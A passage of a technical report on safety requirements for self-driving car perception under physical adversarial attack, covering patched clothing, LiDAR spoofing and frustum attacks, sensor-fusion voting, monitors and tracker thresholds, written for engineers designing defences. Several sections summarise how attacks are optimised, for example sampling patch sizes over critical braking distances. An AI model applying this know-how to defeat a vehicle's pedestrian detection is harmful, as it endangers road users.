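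### Adversarial training for detectors

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to reduce its error L on clean images. Adversarial training, in the form Yan and Yin give, reduces the error on the worst permitted version x′ of each image:

min over θ of E[ max over x′ of L(f_θ(x′), y) ]

Here f_θ is the network, y is the correct answer and E is the average over the training images. In practice, a short gradient attack approximates the inner maximum, so the network learns to resist the attacks that the training program finds, with no guarantee against others.

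Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, found that training a detector against patches on one kind of object can leave it vulnerable to patches on another. They counted an attack as successful if the detector missed the object, gave it the wrong class or placed it badly. After they trained a detector on patched stop signs, patches on stop signs succeeded in 9 to 19 percent of images, down from 38 to 85 percent. But patches on people still succeeded in 65 to 68 percent of images, about as often as with no defence.

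Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, trained for a wider range of attacks. They put a patch at a random place on an object, divided it into 64 squares and kept the half where changes affected the error most. They also added faint noise to the whole image. They then attacked the trained detector with full knowledge of it. Its average precision for people was 78 under a patch attack, compared with 37 for the undefended detector. Against two kinds of adversarial clothing, which cover most of the body, average precision rose from almost zero to 60 and 56. Training on square patches alone achieved almost nothing. The choice of network also matters, because a transformer-based detector with the same training scored only 17 against one of the clothing patterns.

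Adversarial training adds no computing time in the car, but it can make the network less precise on unaltered images. Li and colleagues' detector lost less than one point of precision on people, and Wu and colleagues' detector lost about two points across 80 kinds of object. In *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026), precision fell from 78.7 to 64.1 on a standard photo collection. Such a loss affects how well the car detects pedestrians in general, whereas very few pedestrians will ever wear an adversarial jacket.

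Lébé and colleagues also tried to gain robustness without losing precision on unattacked images, by limiting how much each layer can amplify a change in its input. On KITTI, a set of real driving images, an attack that makes detectors miss objects reduced an ordinary detector's precision from 79.8 to 32.7, but reduced that of one of their constrained detectors only from 80.0 to 76.3. Training took about twice as long, but the finished network runs at normal speed.

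However, the attacks were tiny. With colour values running from 0 to 1, the attacker could change the image by a distance of at most 1 (the square root of the summed squared changes). Turning one pixel from black to white is a change of 1.73. The jacket panel in the running example covers about 150 pixels at 60 m, and changing all their colour values by half the range is a change of about 10.6. Results from such small attacks are good evidence about sensitivity to faint noise, but they can't support a requirement about jackets.

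### Guarantees from masking and voting

A certified defence comes with a proof that, for a particular image, no patch up to a stated size can change a stated part of the output, whatever the patch's pattern. An adaptive attacker gains nothing from knowing the defence as long as the patch stays within the stated limits.

*Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes voting as a mainstream way to get such a proof for image classifiers. Suppose a classifier casts one vote for each vertical strip of the image, where strips are 20 pixels wide and one starts at every pixel column. A patch 30 pixels wide touches at most 30 + 20 − 1 = 49 strips. If all 49 votes switch from "pedestrian" to the runner-up, the lead shrinks by 98, so the patch cannot change the label if the lead was more than 98. The proof covers the image's label but not the pedestrian's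 position, which the planner also needs.

Other methods guarantee only a warning. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses masks to guarantee that the system detects every harmful patched version of a certified image. Braking at every warning would again make phantom braking easier to cause.

The usual reference for detectors is still an older method, *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022). It draws 30 horizontal and 30 vertical lines across the image and blanks out each side of each line in turn, which gives 120 partly blank copies. An ordinary detector then searches the copies and the original. If a line runs beside the patch, one of the copies excludes the patch entirely, so nothing the attacker prints can affect the detections in that copy. The software then removes duplicate detections and keeps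 the rest.

The guarantee is weakest when the patch can lie on the object, as in the running example. With a patch covering 1 percent of the image, Xiang and colleagues could certify 59 percent of the objects in one photo collection when the patch was far from the object, but only 18 percent when it could lie on the object. In a harder collection, the figure for patches that could lie on the object was 15.5 percent. Even for certified objects, the proof guarantees only a box that overlaps part of the object. Precision on images without a patch fell by about one point.

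A patch size given as a share of the image also means little on the road. If the example camera's image is 1,080 pixels high, a square patch covering 1 percent of it has sides of 144 pixels. The pedestrian is 47 pixels tall at 60 m and 123 at 23 m, so this patch could hide her completely from people and machines throughout the approach. The jacket panel covers only 0.007 percent of the image at 60 m and 0.05 percent at 23 m. Certification should succeed more often for a patch that small, but the horizontal lines are 35 pixels apart, so only one or two of them cross her at 60 m. The detector would have to recognise her from part of a very small figure. Engineers would need to repeat the certification on recorded approaches, with more lines and the patch measured in square metres of cloth.

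Computing time is the other obstacle. Wu and colleagues found that ObjectSeeker took 97 times as long as the plain detector. Their small vehicle computer ran the plain detector at 67 frames a second, so ObjectSeeker would process one or two images in the 2.7 seconds available. Xiang and colleagues estimated that ObjectSeeker would take 40 milliseconds per image with eight graphics processors and other optimisations.

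The method also gives an attacker 121 chances to create a phantom object, because a confident detection in any one copy can survive to the output.

Wu and colleagues' own defence runs faster but gives up the guarantee. It uses random numbers to generate ten variants of the detector for every image, so an attacker cannot know which variants will process a patch. Patches on people succeeded in 9 to 17 percent of images with the defence, compared with 59 to 69 percent without it. In tests with a real vehicle at 20 km/h, recording ten frames a second, the defence cut the success rate of one stop-sign patch from 76 to 31 percent. An attacker who knew everything except the random numbers raised the success rate on stop-sign photographs from about 20 to 26 percent. The full version ran at 5.4 frames a second on the researchers' computer, which would leave 14 frames of the pedestrian instead of 26.

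These measured rates apply only to the attacks tested, whereas the certified rates cover every attack within a stated threat model. In a test by Zheng and colleagues, the best uncertified defence reached a precision of 87 against a single patch, compared with 69 for ObjectSeeker, a certified defence, but the 87 applies only to the attack they ran.

### From missed images to a missed pedestrian

Li and colleagues tested their trained detector on four videos of people in adversarial clothing. It detected the people in most frames, but the car's safety depends on which frames those were.

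Take the 17.2 percent of images in which rectangular patches on people still beat Wu and colleagues' defence, and assume that the same average applies to frames on the approach. The tracker needs three detections in a row somewhere in the 26 frames. The chance that it never gets them depends on how the misses fall:

| How the misses fall | Approaches in which the tracker never confirms her |
|---|---|
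| Evenly, four or five in every approach | 0% |
| Independently from frame to frame | 0.004% |
| All or nothing: some approaches lose every frame | 17% |
| Every third frame, in as many approaches as possible | 56% |

The second row comes from a recurrence. Let q be the chance of a miss in one frame, p = 1 − q, and aₙ the chance of n frames without three detections in a row. The sequence must begin with a miss, with one detection and a miss, or with two detections and a miss, so

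aₙ = q·aₙ₋₁ + p·q·aₙ₋₂ + p²·q·aₙ₋₃, with a₀ = a₁ = a₂ = 1

The bound in the last row holds even if misses are not independent. Breaking up every run of three detections in 26 frames takes at least eight misses. At a miss rate of q per frame, the average approach contains 26q misses, so at most 26q/8, or 3.25q, of approaches can contain eight or more. Engineers can therefore be sure that fewer than 1 percent of approaches will fail if the miss rate per image under the worst patch is below about 0.3 percent. All the measured defences have miss rates well above that.

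The calculation that assumes independence is far too optimistic for a patch. Wu and colleagues drove a camera towards a patched stop sign from 20 m. The patch had no effect until 12 m. It fooled the undefended detector in 78 percent of frames between 12 and 8 m, and in every frame between 8 and 4 m. The average rate over the whole approach would have looked moderate. That patch would have worked too late to endanger the pedestrian in the running example, but an attacker could print a larger or coarser one to work at 40 m.

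Average precision can't be converted into a rate of failed approaches, because it combines misses with false alarms over many confidence thresholds. Testers need the raw record of hits and misses at the threshold the car uses. They should drive whole approaches with one patch at a time, apply the tracker's rule to each record, and report the share of failed approaches for the worst patch. Each approach counts as one trial, even though it contains 26 frames. If none of 299 representative approaches fails, the failure rate is below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence.

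### A sample requirement

For the running example, the network's requirement could read:

*In daylight, while the car approaches at up to 50 km/h, the camera network shall detect a pedestrian in plain view in at least 3 of any 5 consecutive frames between 60 m and 23 m, for any printed pattern covering up to 0.2 m² of her clothing. For the worst pattern that testers can find, no more than 1 percent of approaches may violate this.*

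A "detection" here should mean a box that places her in the car's path and is labeled with any class the planner brakes for. The limit of 0.2 m² is the size of the jacket panel. Clothing that covers the whole body exceeds this limit, so the allocation has to specify another safeguard for that attack.

This requirement does not fit the current tracker, which confirms an object only after three detections in a row. A network that repeats two detections and a miss satisfies "3 of any 5", but the tracker would never confirm the object. The tracker must therefore accept any three detections in five frames, and it would then confirm the pedestrian by about 53 m. This change also makes phantom objects easier to confirm, because an attacker no longer has to fool the network in three consecutive frames.

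With 30 m to spare, engineers could relax the requirement to apply only from 45 m, which still leaves 15 frames. They would need to test whether this makes the requirement easier to meet, because the pedestrian looks larger at 45 m, but so does the pattern, and the camera resolves more of the pattern's detail.

The network needs a matching requirement on phantom objects, such as a limit on how many frames in five may contain a pedestrian who is not there. Wu and colleagues' defence does not address phantom objects, and ObjectSeeker's proof covers only hidden objects, so a manufacturer using either would have to assign that part of the phantom-braking goal to another safeguard.

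### How large the share should be

One view is that the rest of the vehicle absorbs most detector errors, so the network's share can be small. Weast argues that a sensing error counts only if it changes the car's behaviour, and Wu and colleagues cite earlier stop-sign tests suggesting that violations need misses over several frames. Their own simulation partly supports this view. The simulated car began to stop after three detections in a short window, two of them consecutive. It absorbed errors when it had frames to spare, but it had fewer as its speed rose, and the undefended car did much worse under attack. At 40 km/h it missed more than half its stops, even with a patch weakened by partly matching its brightness to the surroundings.

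The opposing view is that the other safeguards inherit the detector's errors. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri argue in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* that perception feeds planning and control so directly that an attack's effects can spread, and that sensor fusion or trajectory optimisation can amplify them. Software that reads only the detector's output also cannot distinguish a clear road from one with a hidden pedestrian if the detector returns the same empty list for both. A tracker can retain the pedestrian's position from earlier frames, but only if the network detected her at least once. The faster version of Wu and colleagues' defence has the same weakness, because it switches on only when an object it was already tracking disappears.

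The second view is right about any safeguard that reads only the camera network's output. Such a safeguard should get no credit against a patch that works from the moment the person comes into view. The first view is right about short misses, and possibly about long ones if the car has another source of information.

Engineers can determine how much a given vehicle depends on its camera network's robustness with a closed-loop test like that of Singh and colleagues. They delete the pedestrian from the network's output and leave the other safeguards working. If the car still stops when the pedestrian is missing for all 26 frames, in every condition the goal covers, the pedestrian goal does not depend on the network's robustness to attacks on the camera alone. If the car hits the pedestrian, the network must be robust enough to limit its misses to patterns in which the car still stops. Engineers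 can find the corresponding limit for phantom braking by inserting a false pedestrian for longer and longer periods.

Testers should then repeat the runs with real patches, both with and without the network's defence. If the defence reduces collisions, it may be worth the lost accuracy and extra computing time. If it makes no difference, the money is better spent on another safeguard. A car that relies on cameras alone will probably fail the full deletion test. Its network would then have to carry nearly the whole pedestrian goal, and no published defence has been shown to make that possible.

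## What sensor fusion can and cannot carry

An adversarial patch on a jacket changes what the camera records, but not the echoes that reach a LiDAR or a radar. A car with all three sensors can still stop for a pedestrian whom its camera network misses, as long as the fusion software acts on the other sensors' evidence. Fusion's ability to meet the pedestrian and phantom-braking goals depends on the number of sensors, what each one measures and how the software combines them.

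### How many channels a vote needs

Suppose each of n channels produces its own list of objects, and the car brakes when at least k channels report the same object. The attacker can make f of the channels report or omit anything, and the other channels are correct.

To create a phantom object, the attacker needs k reports. The correct channels supply none, so the attack fails if

k ≥ f + 1

To hide the pedestrian, the attacker withholds f reports. The remaining n − f channels still report her, so the car brakes if

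k ≤ n − f

A value of k that satisfies both conditions exists only if f + 1 ≤ n − f, which means

n ≥ 2f + 1

With two channels and one under attack, the first condition requires k to be at least 2 and the second requires it to be at most 1, so no voting rule satisfies both. Three channels are enough if two must agree. To withstand two compromised channels, a car needs five channels, three of which must agree.

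Assuming that every other channel is correct is optimistic at night or in fog. If m further channels may miss the pedestrian by accident, the second condition becomes k ≤ n − f − m, and the car needs at least 2f + m + 1 channels. With one attacked sensor and one that fails in the dark, the car needs four. In a car with only a camera, LiDAR and radar, an attacker who erases the pedestrian from the LiDAR data on a dark road leaves only the radar detecting her, which is too few votes to confirm the detection.

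### When the sensors measure different things

Secure state estimation is the more general problem of recovering a system's true state when an attacker controls some of its sensors. Suppose only two sensors can distinguish a pedestrian at 40 m from one at 50 m. An attacker who can falsify either sensor, but not both, can produce the same readings in both cases by making the first sensor report 50 m when the pedestrian is at 40 m, and the second report 40 m when the pedestrian is at 50 m. If an attacker controls up to f sensors, the software can always recover the true state only if the remaining sensors can still determine it after any 2f are removed. When each sensor can determine the state alone, this condition reduces to the 2f + 1 rule.

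A camera, a LiDAR and a radar do not meet this condition for distance, because the camera measures only direction. If the radar places the pedestrian at 40 m and the LiDAR places her at 50 m, a single camera image is consistent with both distances. Two of the sensors can therefore outvote a third that is wrong about whether she is there, but not necessarily one that is wrong about how far away she is.

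A network can estimate distance from a single image, for example from how tall a person appears, and this gives the camera a rough vote. Interval fusion can use it. Each sensor supplies a range that should contain the true distance, and the software finds every distance that lies in at least n − f of these ranges. It then keeps the whole span from the nearest such distance to the farthest. The true distance must be in that span if no more than f sensors are wrong. The following example has f = 1 and a pedestrian at 40 m:

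| Case | Camera | Radar | LiDAR | Fused range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 34–46 m | 39.5–40.5 m | 39.8–40.2 m | 39.5–40.5 m |
| LiDAR reading too far | 34–46 m | 39.5–40.5 m | 45.3–45.7 m | 39.5–45.7 m |
| LiDAR reading too near | 34–46 m | 39.5–40.5 m | 34.3–34.7 m | 34.3–40.5 m |
| LiDAR reading much too near | 34–46 m | 39.5–40.5 m | 20.0–20.4 m | 39.5–40.5 m |

A planner that uses the near end of the fused range never overestimates the pedestrian's distance. The attacker can make her seem about 6 m too close, though a more precise camera estimate would reduce that error. The weak point is the assumption that each correct sensor's range contains the true distance, because a neural network's estimate doesn't guarantee this.

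### Why learned fusion has no vote

Many systems combine the sensors' data inside one neural network, before there are any separate object lists to vote on. The network learns from examples how much weight to give each sensor's features.

A two-out-of-three vote resembles a median, while a trained fusion network is closer to an average. If three sensors measure 40, 41 and 40 m and an attacker changes the last value to 100 m, the median moves only to 41 m, but the average rises to about 60 m. A trained network is more complicated than an average, but ordinary training does not limit how far one sensor's features can move the result. Adding a third sensor to such a network therefore does not provide the protection of a two-out-of-three vote.

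Software that fuses separate detections can rely just as unevenly on its sensors. Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Would Trojans Do?*, added random errors to the inputs of EagerMOT, a tracker that combines camera and LiDAR detections. Errors of 100 pixels in the camera's bounding boxes hardly changed the tracker's performance, but errors of half a metre in the LiDAR detections degraded it badly.

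The same imbalance affects how a whole car drives. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, simulated sensor faults in Baidu's Apollo, using 100 scenarios for each fault and searching for the settings that made it most dangerous. On average, shifting the camera out of position caused a safety violation, such as a collision or blocked traffic, in 0.6 scenarios, while shifting the LiDAR caused one in 90.6. Covering the camera lens caused violations in 25.8, so fusion kept the car safe in about three-quarters of the scenarios. The tests simulated faults rather than attacks, but the results could help an attacker choose which sensor to target.

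Strong light was a common cause of faults in both sensors, overexposing the camera and saturating the LiDAR at the same time. When Tian and colleagues shone a powerful torch at a real vehicle running Apollo, 92 percent of the violations they had sampled from simulation recurred. For faults in a single sensor, the figure was 60 to 82 percent. In the voting formula, a torch that disables two sensors counts as two faults (f = 2), so three channels are not enough.

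### Attacks on fusion from 2021 to 2025

The first attacks on fused perception, and the models they defeated, are now several years old. The attacks remain useful as examples of different ways to circumvent a second sensor.

In 2021, Cao and colleagues designed a single object that was invisible to both camera and LiDAR. As Xie, Cardenas and Kantarcioglu (2025) explain in *Identifying and Patching Vulnerabilities of Camera-LiDAR Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, the method starts with a digital model of an ordinary object and uses gradients to move the points that define its surface. One term of the objective lowers the detector's confidence, another keeps the surface smooth enough for 3D printing, and a third limits how far any point moves. Changing the shape alters both the camera image and the laser echoes, so the attacker doesn't have to synchronise two devices.

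Xie and colleagues used this method in a driving simulator. They put an adversarial object on each target to mislead the LiDAR and added a printed patch to mislead the camera. When they attacked only the camera, a camera-LiDAR detector had an average precision of 0.20 for cars and 0.13 for pedestrians, on a scale from 0 to 1. Similar patches had reduced a related camera-only detector's precision from 0.22 and 0.14 to zero, so the LiDAR apparently made up for most of the damage. When they attacked both sensors, the camera-LiDAR detector's precision also fell to zero. They did not test the LiDAR attack alone, so it is unclear whether the attacker needed the patch.

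Zhu and colleagues extended the approach to camera, LiDAR and radar in 2024. *SoK*, a review of attacks on vehicle perception (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), reports that the attack used both reflective objects and adversarial patches. Voting among the three sensors fails if an object deceives all of them.

The frustum attack, which Hallyburton and colleagues introduced in 2022, changes only the LiDAR data. A box in a camera image corresponds to a region of space that widens with distance from the lens, called a frustum, and an object anywhere in that region can appear inside the box. The attacker moves an object's LiDAR points towards or away from the car within the frustum, so that they still match the camera's detection. If the attack makes a pedestrian seem 10 m farther away than she is, a car whose planner waits until the last moment to brake hits her at about 39 km/h.

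Hallyburton and colleagues (2023) assumed that the attacker had hidden malicious code in the LiDAR unit. The code could read and change the distance measurements but had no access to the camera or the driving software. One of their attacks replayed the last few seconds of LiDAR data in reverse. On a fairly straight road, objects moving backwards along their old paths still overlap many of the camera's bounding boxes, so the fused data looks consistent. This replay made Apollo crash into a stopped car, and a fake object made it brake hard on a clear road. Curran and colleagues cited these Apollo results as rare evidence of an effect on the whole vehicle.

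In 2024, by contrast, Cheng and colleagues attacked only the camera, using adversarial patterns to hide objects from models that fuse camera and LiDAR data. Such attacks can work when the network relies heavily on the image, but the camera attack by Xie and colleagues did much less damage on its own. A manufacturer therefore has to test which sensor its own system relies on most, and repeat the test whenever it retrains the network.

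### Evidence from 2026

Research on attacks against fusion is still limited. Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, published between 2019 and 2025. Only seven attacked fusion, and the review cites just four that coordinated attacks on several sensors. Fifteen of the 48 included real-world tests. Sixteen recommended fusion as a defence, often without showing that it would stop the attack they studied.

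The review by Khan and colleagues also includes an experiment imitating a combined attack with an infrared projector and a LiDAR spoofer. They pasted a pedestrian into a camera image and inserted matching points into the LiDAR data. The detector reported the phantom pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car in the scene. However, the detector was PointPillars, which the review describes as an algorithm for LiDAR data. The fake points alone probably explain the result, so the experiment is weak evidence about fusion. On the street, an attacker would also have to align the two signals to within about 10 to 50 milliseconds and get enough infrared light through the camera's filter, whereas a single deceptive object avoids both problems.

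Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested five models that combine a camera with radar, two for detecting objects and three for estimating depth. They applied eight kinds of camera disturbance, including blur and lens distortion, and three kinds of radar disturbance.

For the two object detectors, the mildest vertical motion blur reduced average precision from 0.363 to 0.290 and from 0.473 to 0.407. The strongest reduced it by about a quarter. The same mild blur more than tripled one depth model's average error. The radar disturbances had much smaller effects on detection. Removing 70 percent of the radar points reduced precision from 0.380 to 0.370 in one detector and from 0.575 to 0.559 in the other. (The clean scores differ between the camera and radar tests, so only the changes within each test are comparable.)

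A loss of a quarter may understate the damage, because Zhou and colleagues altered images from only the front camera, one of six on the dataset's cars. Each detector's score barely varied across most of the strongest camera disturbances, staying near 0.27 for one and 0.35 for the other. This is likely because the detectors had lost most of what the front camera contributes, and their remaining score came from the other directions. If so, the intact radar did little to replace the front camera.

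The way these models use radar would explain that. According to Zhou and colleagues, such detectors commonly propose objects from the camera image first and then keep only the radar points that match a proposal. This filters out fake radar points, which is why the models look robust to radar attacks. But it also filters out the real echo of a pedestrian the camera missed. Such a design protects against phantom braking caused by radar attacks, but the radar adds little protection for a pedestrian in an adversarial jacket.

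Zhou and colleagues disturbed only one sensor at a time and did not optimise the disturbances against the models. Their results therefore give no upper limit on the damage an adaptive attacker could do, and they do not cover an object that deceives the camera and the radar together.

### Monitoring disagreement between sensors

If an attack changes only one sensor's data, the software can look for disagreement with the others. Hallyburton and colleagues built such a monitor into a tracker that gives every object a running score L, the logarithm of the odds that the object is real. A matching detection raises the score. If a sensor that normally detects such objects with probability P_D finds nothing, the score changes by

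ΔL = log(1 − P_D)

Suppose the LiDAR detects a fake object in every frame, and each match adds 3 to the score. The camera detects nothing. With a detection probability P_D of 0.9, each miss subtracts 2.3, so the score still rises by 0.7 per frame. Starting from even odds, the tracker's estimated probability that the object is real reaches 99.9 percent after ten frames. The LiDAR can therefore confirm an object alone, even though the tracker takes input from both sensors.

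The monitor keeps a separate score for each sensor and rejects an object if the scores differ too much. In this example, the LiDAR's score is 30 after ten frames and the camera's is −23. With a limit of 20 on the difference, the monitor would reject the fake object by the fourth frame.

The monitor is less effective against the frustum attack because the camera detects something in the right direction. Hallyburton and colleagues therefore tested a second defence, track-to-track fusion. A separate network estimates three-dimensional positions from the camera image, each sensor tracks objects independently, and the software compares the finished tracks, so a LiDAR track at 20 m no longer matches a camera track at 40 m.

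They tested four designs on 36 recorded scenes from KITTI. A scene counts as a false danger if the attack made the car perceive an unsafe situation in more frames than before:

| Design | False danger from a fake object | False danger from a frustum attack | Extra missed objects per frame when the attack removes an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR only | 97% of scenes | 65% of scenes | 0.49 |
| Camera-LiDAR fusion | 56% | 60% | 0.06 |
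| Fusion with monitor | 25% | 35% | 0.42 |
| Track-to-track fusion | 3% | 0% | 0.43 |

Both defences greatly reduced false danger, although the reversed recording still caused it in 14 percent of scenes with track-to-track fusion. But when the attacker removed a real object from the LiDAR data, both missed about seven times as many additional objects as plain fusion did. They cannot distinguish an object added to one sensor's data from one removed from the other's, and they reject the object in both cases. This is the two-channel limit from the voting formula. In the running example, the monitor would delete a pedestrian who appeared in the LiDAR data but not in the camera's.

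The paper's safety measure does not capture this drawback, because it counts only cases in which the car perceives danger on a safe road. A car that drives towards a pedestrian it has missed scores as safe. Hallyburton and colleagues acknowledge the gap and recommend simulator tests for cases in which the car perceives a dangerous road as safe. Track-to-track fusion also missed more objects than the other designs when there was no attack.

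A monitor is more useful if it passes on a disagreement between two sensors instead of deleting the object. A third sensor could then settle the disagreement, if it can detect pedestrians by itself and the attack does not reach it. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing each sensor's output with a prediction from earlier frames to find which one has changed, but they did not test this. The comparison offers little help against a patch that has hidden the pedestrian since she came into view.

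### Certificates for several sensors

The derivation above certifies a two-out-of-three vote against any attack, provided that at most one channel is wrong. Learned fusion needs a different kind of proof. Xie and colleagues list certified robustness as a possible defence for multi-sensor models but do not test it.

One approach extends the masking methods for images to several sensors. The software draws many random samples of the data, keeping each pixel with probability s and each LiDAR point with probability u, and asks the network for each sample whether a given region contains a pedestrian. The majority answer wins. If the attacker has altered a pixels and b LiDAR points, the share of samples that contain any altered data is, on average,

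ρ = 1 − (1 − s)^a · (1 − u)^b

The attack can change only the answers for those samples. Each changed answer takes one vote from "pedestrian" and gives one to "no pedestrian", so the majority stays the same if "pedestrian" leads by more than 2ρ of all the votes.

This proof is nearly useless against the adversarial jacket if it depends on the camera. A lead cannot exceed 100 percent of the votes, so ρ must be below one half. The patch covers about 150 pixels at 60 m, so each sample can keep at most 0.46 percent of the pixels. The pedestrian covers about 650 pixels, so the network would have to recognise her from about three pixels. Driving closer doesn't help, because the patch grows in the image as fast as she does.

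The certificate could still hold if the network recognises the pedestrian from the LiDAR data alone and the attacker has not altered that data. In that case, the pedestrian safety goal depends on the LiDAR, and a separate LiDAR detector would be easier to check than the network.

### What a fusion requirement may claim

The strongest claim that each design can support against an attack on one channel follows from the voting rule:

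| Design | Hidden pedestrian | Phantom object |
|---|---|---|
| Two channels, either can trigger the brakes | Protected | Not protected |
| Two channels, both must agree | Not protected | Protected |
| Two channels with a monitor that rejects disagreements | Not protected | Protected |
| Three channels, two must agree | Protected | Protected |
| Learned fusion, any number of sensors | Only the rate measured for each tested attack | Only the rate measured for each tested attack |

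For a two-out-of-three vote in the running example, engineers could write:

*In daylight, on a dry road and at up to 50 km/h, if an attack makes any one of the camera, LiDAR and radar channels give arbitrary output, the fusion software shall still confirm a pedestrian in plain view before she is 23 m away. It shall not confirm any object that both of the other channels correctly leave out.*

This requirement depends on conditions that the allocation has to state. Each channel must be able to detect a pedestrian without help from the others, which rules out radar software that only checks the camera's proposals. It may also rule out a radar too coarse to pick out a person beside a parked car, which would leave the vehicle with only two channels for detecting pedestrians. The software also needs a rule for deciding when two reports refer to the same object. If the rule accepts positions up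 to 5 m apart, an attacker can shift the pedestrian's reported position by up to 5 m and the reports will still match.

To test the requirement, engineers can falsify one channel at a time in recorded approaches. They should delete the pedestrian, shift her along the camera's line of sight, insert a phantom object and replay old data, each as a separate test. Four tests on each of three channels make 12 per approach. Learned fusion has no separate object lists to edit, so engineers have to falsify the raw sensor data and optimise the changes against the network.

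The requirement does not protect against a lamp that blinds two sensors or an object that deceives all three. For every such attack on the agreed list, the allocation should give fusion no credit and specify another safeguard.

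## What tracking over time can and cannot carry

A car whose sensors are all vulnerable to the same attack can still compare each new reading with earlier ones. The tracker does this to bridge short gaps in detection and ignore brief false detections, but an attacker can make these errors last longer.

### How a tracker predicts, associates, confirms and deletes

Wu, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Tracking*, describe the usual parts of a tracker that works from a detector's output. For each object, the tracker stores the position, size and shape of its box in the image, and how fast the position and size are changing. When a new frame arrives, a Kalman filter predicts where the box should be now, typically by assuming constant velocity. The tracker then compares the new detections with the predicted boxes and chooses the pairing that fits best overall. Some trackers also compare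 the objects' appearance. Finally, the filter corrects its prediction:

new estimate = prediction + K × (detection − prediction)

For a position, K lies between 0 and 1. The more noise engineers expect in the detections, the smaller K becomes and the more the filter relies on its own prediction. A similar correction updates the velocity.

Two thresholds control which objects the planner receives. The tracker confirms an object after H detections and deletes it after R frames in a row without one. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) cites a recommendation of 0.2 seconds for H and 2 seconds for R, or 6 and 60 frames at 30 frames a second.

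A long R helps one vehicle-level goal and harms the other. If the tracker keeps a pedestrian for two seconds after the network stops detecting her, the car can drive 28 m before the tracker drops her. But the tracker also keeps a phantom object for two seconds after the false data stops. Braking at 6 m/s² for that long slows the car by 43 km/h, nearly three times the 15 km/h allowed. To stay within that limit, the tracker in the running example could keep an undetected object for at most six frames, unless the planner brakes more gently for objects that the network no longer detects.

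### From a detection rate to a confirmation

The sample requirement for the camera network needs a tracker that confirms an object after three detections in five frames. Suppose an attack cuts the chance of detecting the pedestrian to 0.3 per frame. If the frames are independent, the chance that one window of five confirms her is

10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.163

The 26 available frames contain five separate windows, and the chance that at least one of them confirms her is 1 − (1 − 0.163)⁵, or 0.59. A real tracker checks the last five frames after every new one, which raises the chance to 0.78. But if the attack works in either every frame or none, extra windows don't help:

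| Confirmation rule | Frames independent | All frames succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5, one window | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| 3 of 5, five separate windows | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| 3 of 5, checked after each of 26 frames | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| 3 in a row, anywhere in 26 frames | 0.39 | 0.30 |

If frames are independent, the looser rule doubles the chance of confirming both her and a phantom pedestrian who appears in 30 percent of frames.

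Under the 3-of-5 rule, the network can detect a pedestrian in as many as 11 of the 26 frames without the tracker ever confirming her. This happens when two detections are followed by three misses, over and over. Preventing confirmation therefore takes at least 15 misses, compared with eight when the tracker needs three detections in a row. By the same counting argument as before, fewer than 1 percent of approaches can fail if the miss rate per image is below about 0.58 percent, whatever the pattern of misses. With the three-in-a-row rule, the miss rate had to be below about 0.3 percent.

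### Attacks that fooled the detector but not the car

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether published attacks on stop signs would make a car drive past the sign. They printed signs altered by three attack methods at full size, filmed them beside a real road from 45 m down to 4 m, and measured how often each of four detectors found the sign in each stretch. They then simulated the drive, randomly deleting the sign from the detector's output to match the measured rates. The simulated car had a Kalman filter tracker, a planner from Apollo and a speed controller from OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system.

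The attacks fooled the detectors in 5 to 71 percent of cases on average, but caused no violations at 25, 30 or 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h), because the tracker was always already tracking the sign before the car needed to brake. At 30 mph, for example, the car needed about 15 m to stop, and one detector found the altered sign in 90 percent of frames when it was between 20 and 15 m away.

The 71 percent figure also overstates that attack's effect. The detector could not find even an unaltered sign beyond 20 m, and the average includes those frames as successes for the attacker. By the same measure, the success rate with an unaltered sign would have been 66 percent.

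Wang and colleagues then changed how the attacker designs the pattern. Earlier methods sampled all image sizes equally often. But a sign's size s in the image is inversely proportional to its distance, so as a car approaches at steady speed, the sign appears small for much longer than it appears large. The number of frames at each size is proportional to 1/s², and the new method samples sizes in that proportion. It also samples only distances between the point where the detector first finds the sign and the point where the car must brake, because the detector's output after that hardly matters.

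The three attacks they redesigned targeted versions of YOLO, a widely used family of detectors:

| Detector | Fooled, all distances | Fooled, critical distances | Violations after redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 71% → 88% | 33% → 85% | 100% at 25 mph |
| YOLOv3 | 53% → 70% | 34% → 66% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
| YOLOv5 | 41% → 62% | 27% → 57% | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

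Combining realistic sizes with critical distances raised violations from zero to around 70 percent on average, although the overall rate of fooling the detector rose by only about 20 percentage points. Realistic sizes alone raised violations to 20 percent, and critical distances alone raised them to 28 percent.

Gentler braking made the original attack more dangerous. At 35 mph, a car braking at 6 m/s² needs about 20 m to stop, and the original YOLOv5 attack caused no violations. At 3.4 m/s² the car needs 36 m, so the tracker must confirm the sign from farther away, where the pattern works better. The attack then succeeded in 20 percent of runs with Apollo's settings (H = 4, R = 6) and 50 percent with the settings of Autoware, another open-source driving system (H = 3, R = 5). The redesigned attack had an average success rate of 98 percent across all the settings tested.

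The results for pedestrians are less reassuring than those for signs. An existing adversarial T-shirt, designed without considering the tracker, caused collisions in 47 percent of simulated runs, and a redesigned one caused them in 82 percent. At 30 mph, close to the speed in the running example, the original shirt caused collisions in 10 to 100 percent of runs, depending on the detector.

The car in these tests relied on its camera, and the attacker had full knowledge of the detector. The first experiment also deleted detections at random, which treats the frames within each stretch as independent, so its lack of violations is weaker evidence for tracking than it looks.

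### Cars that remember signs

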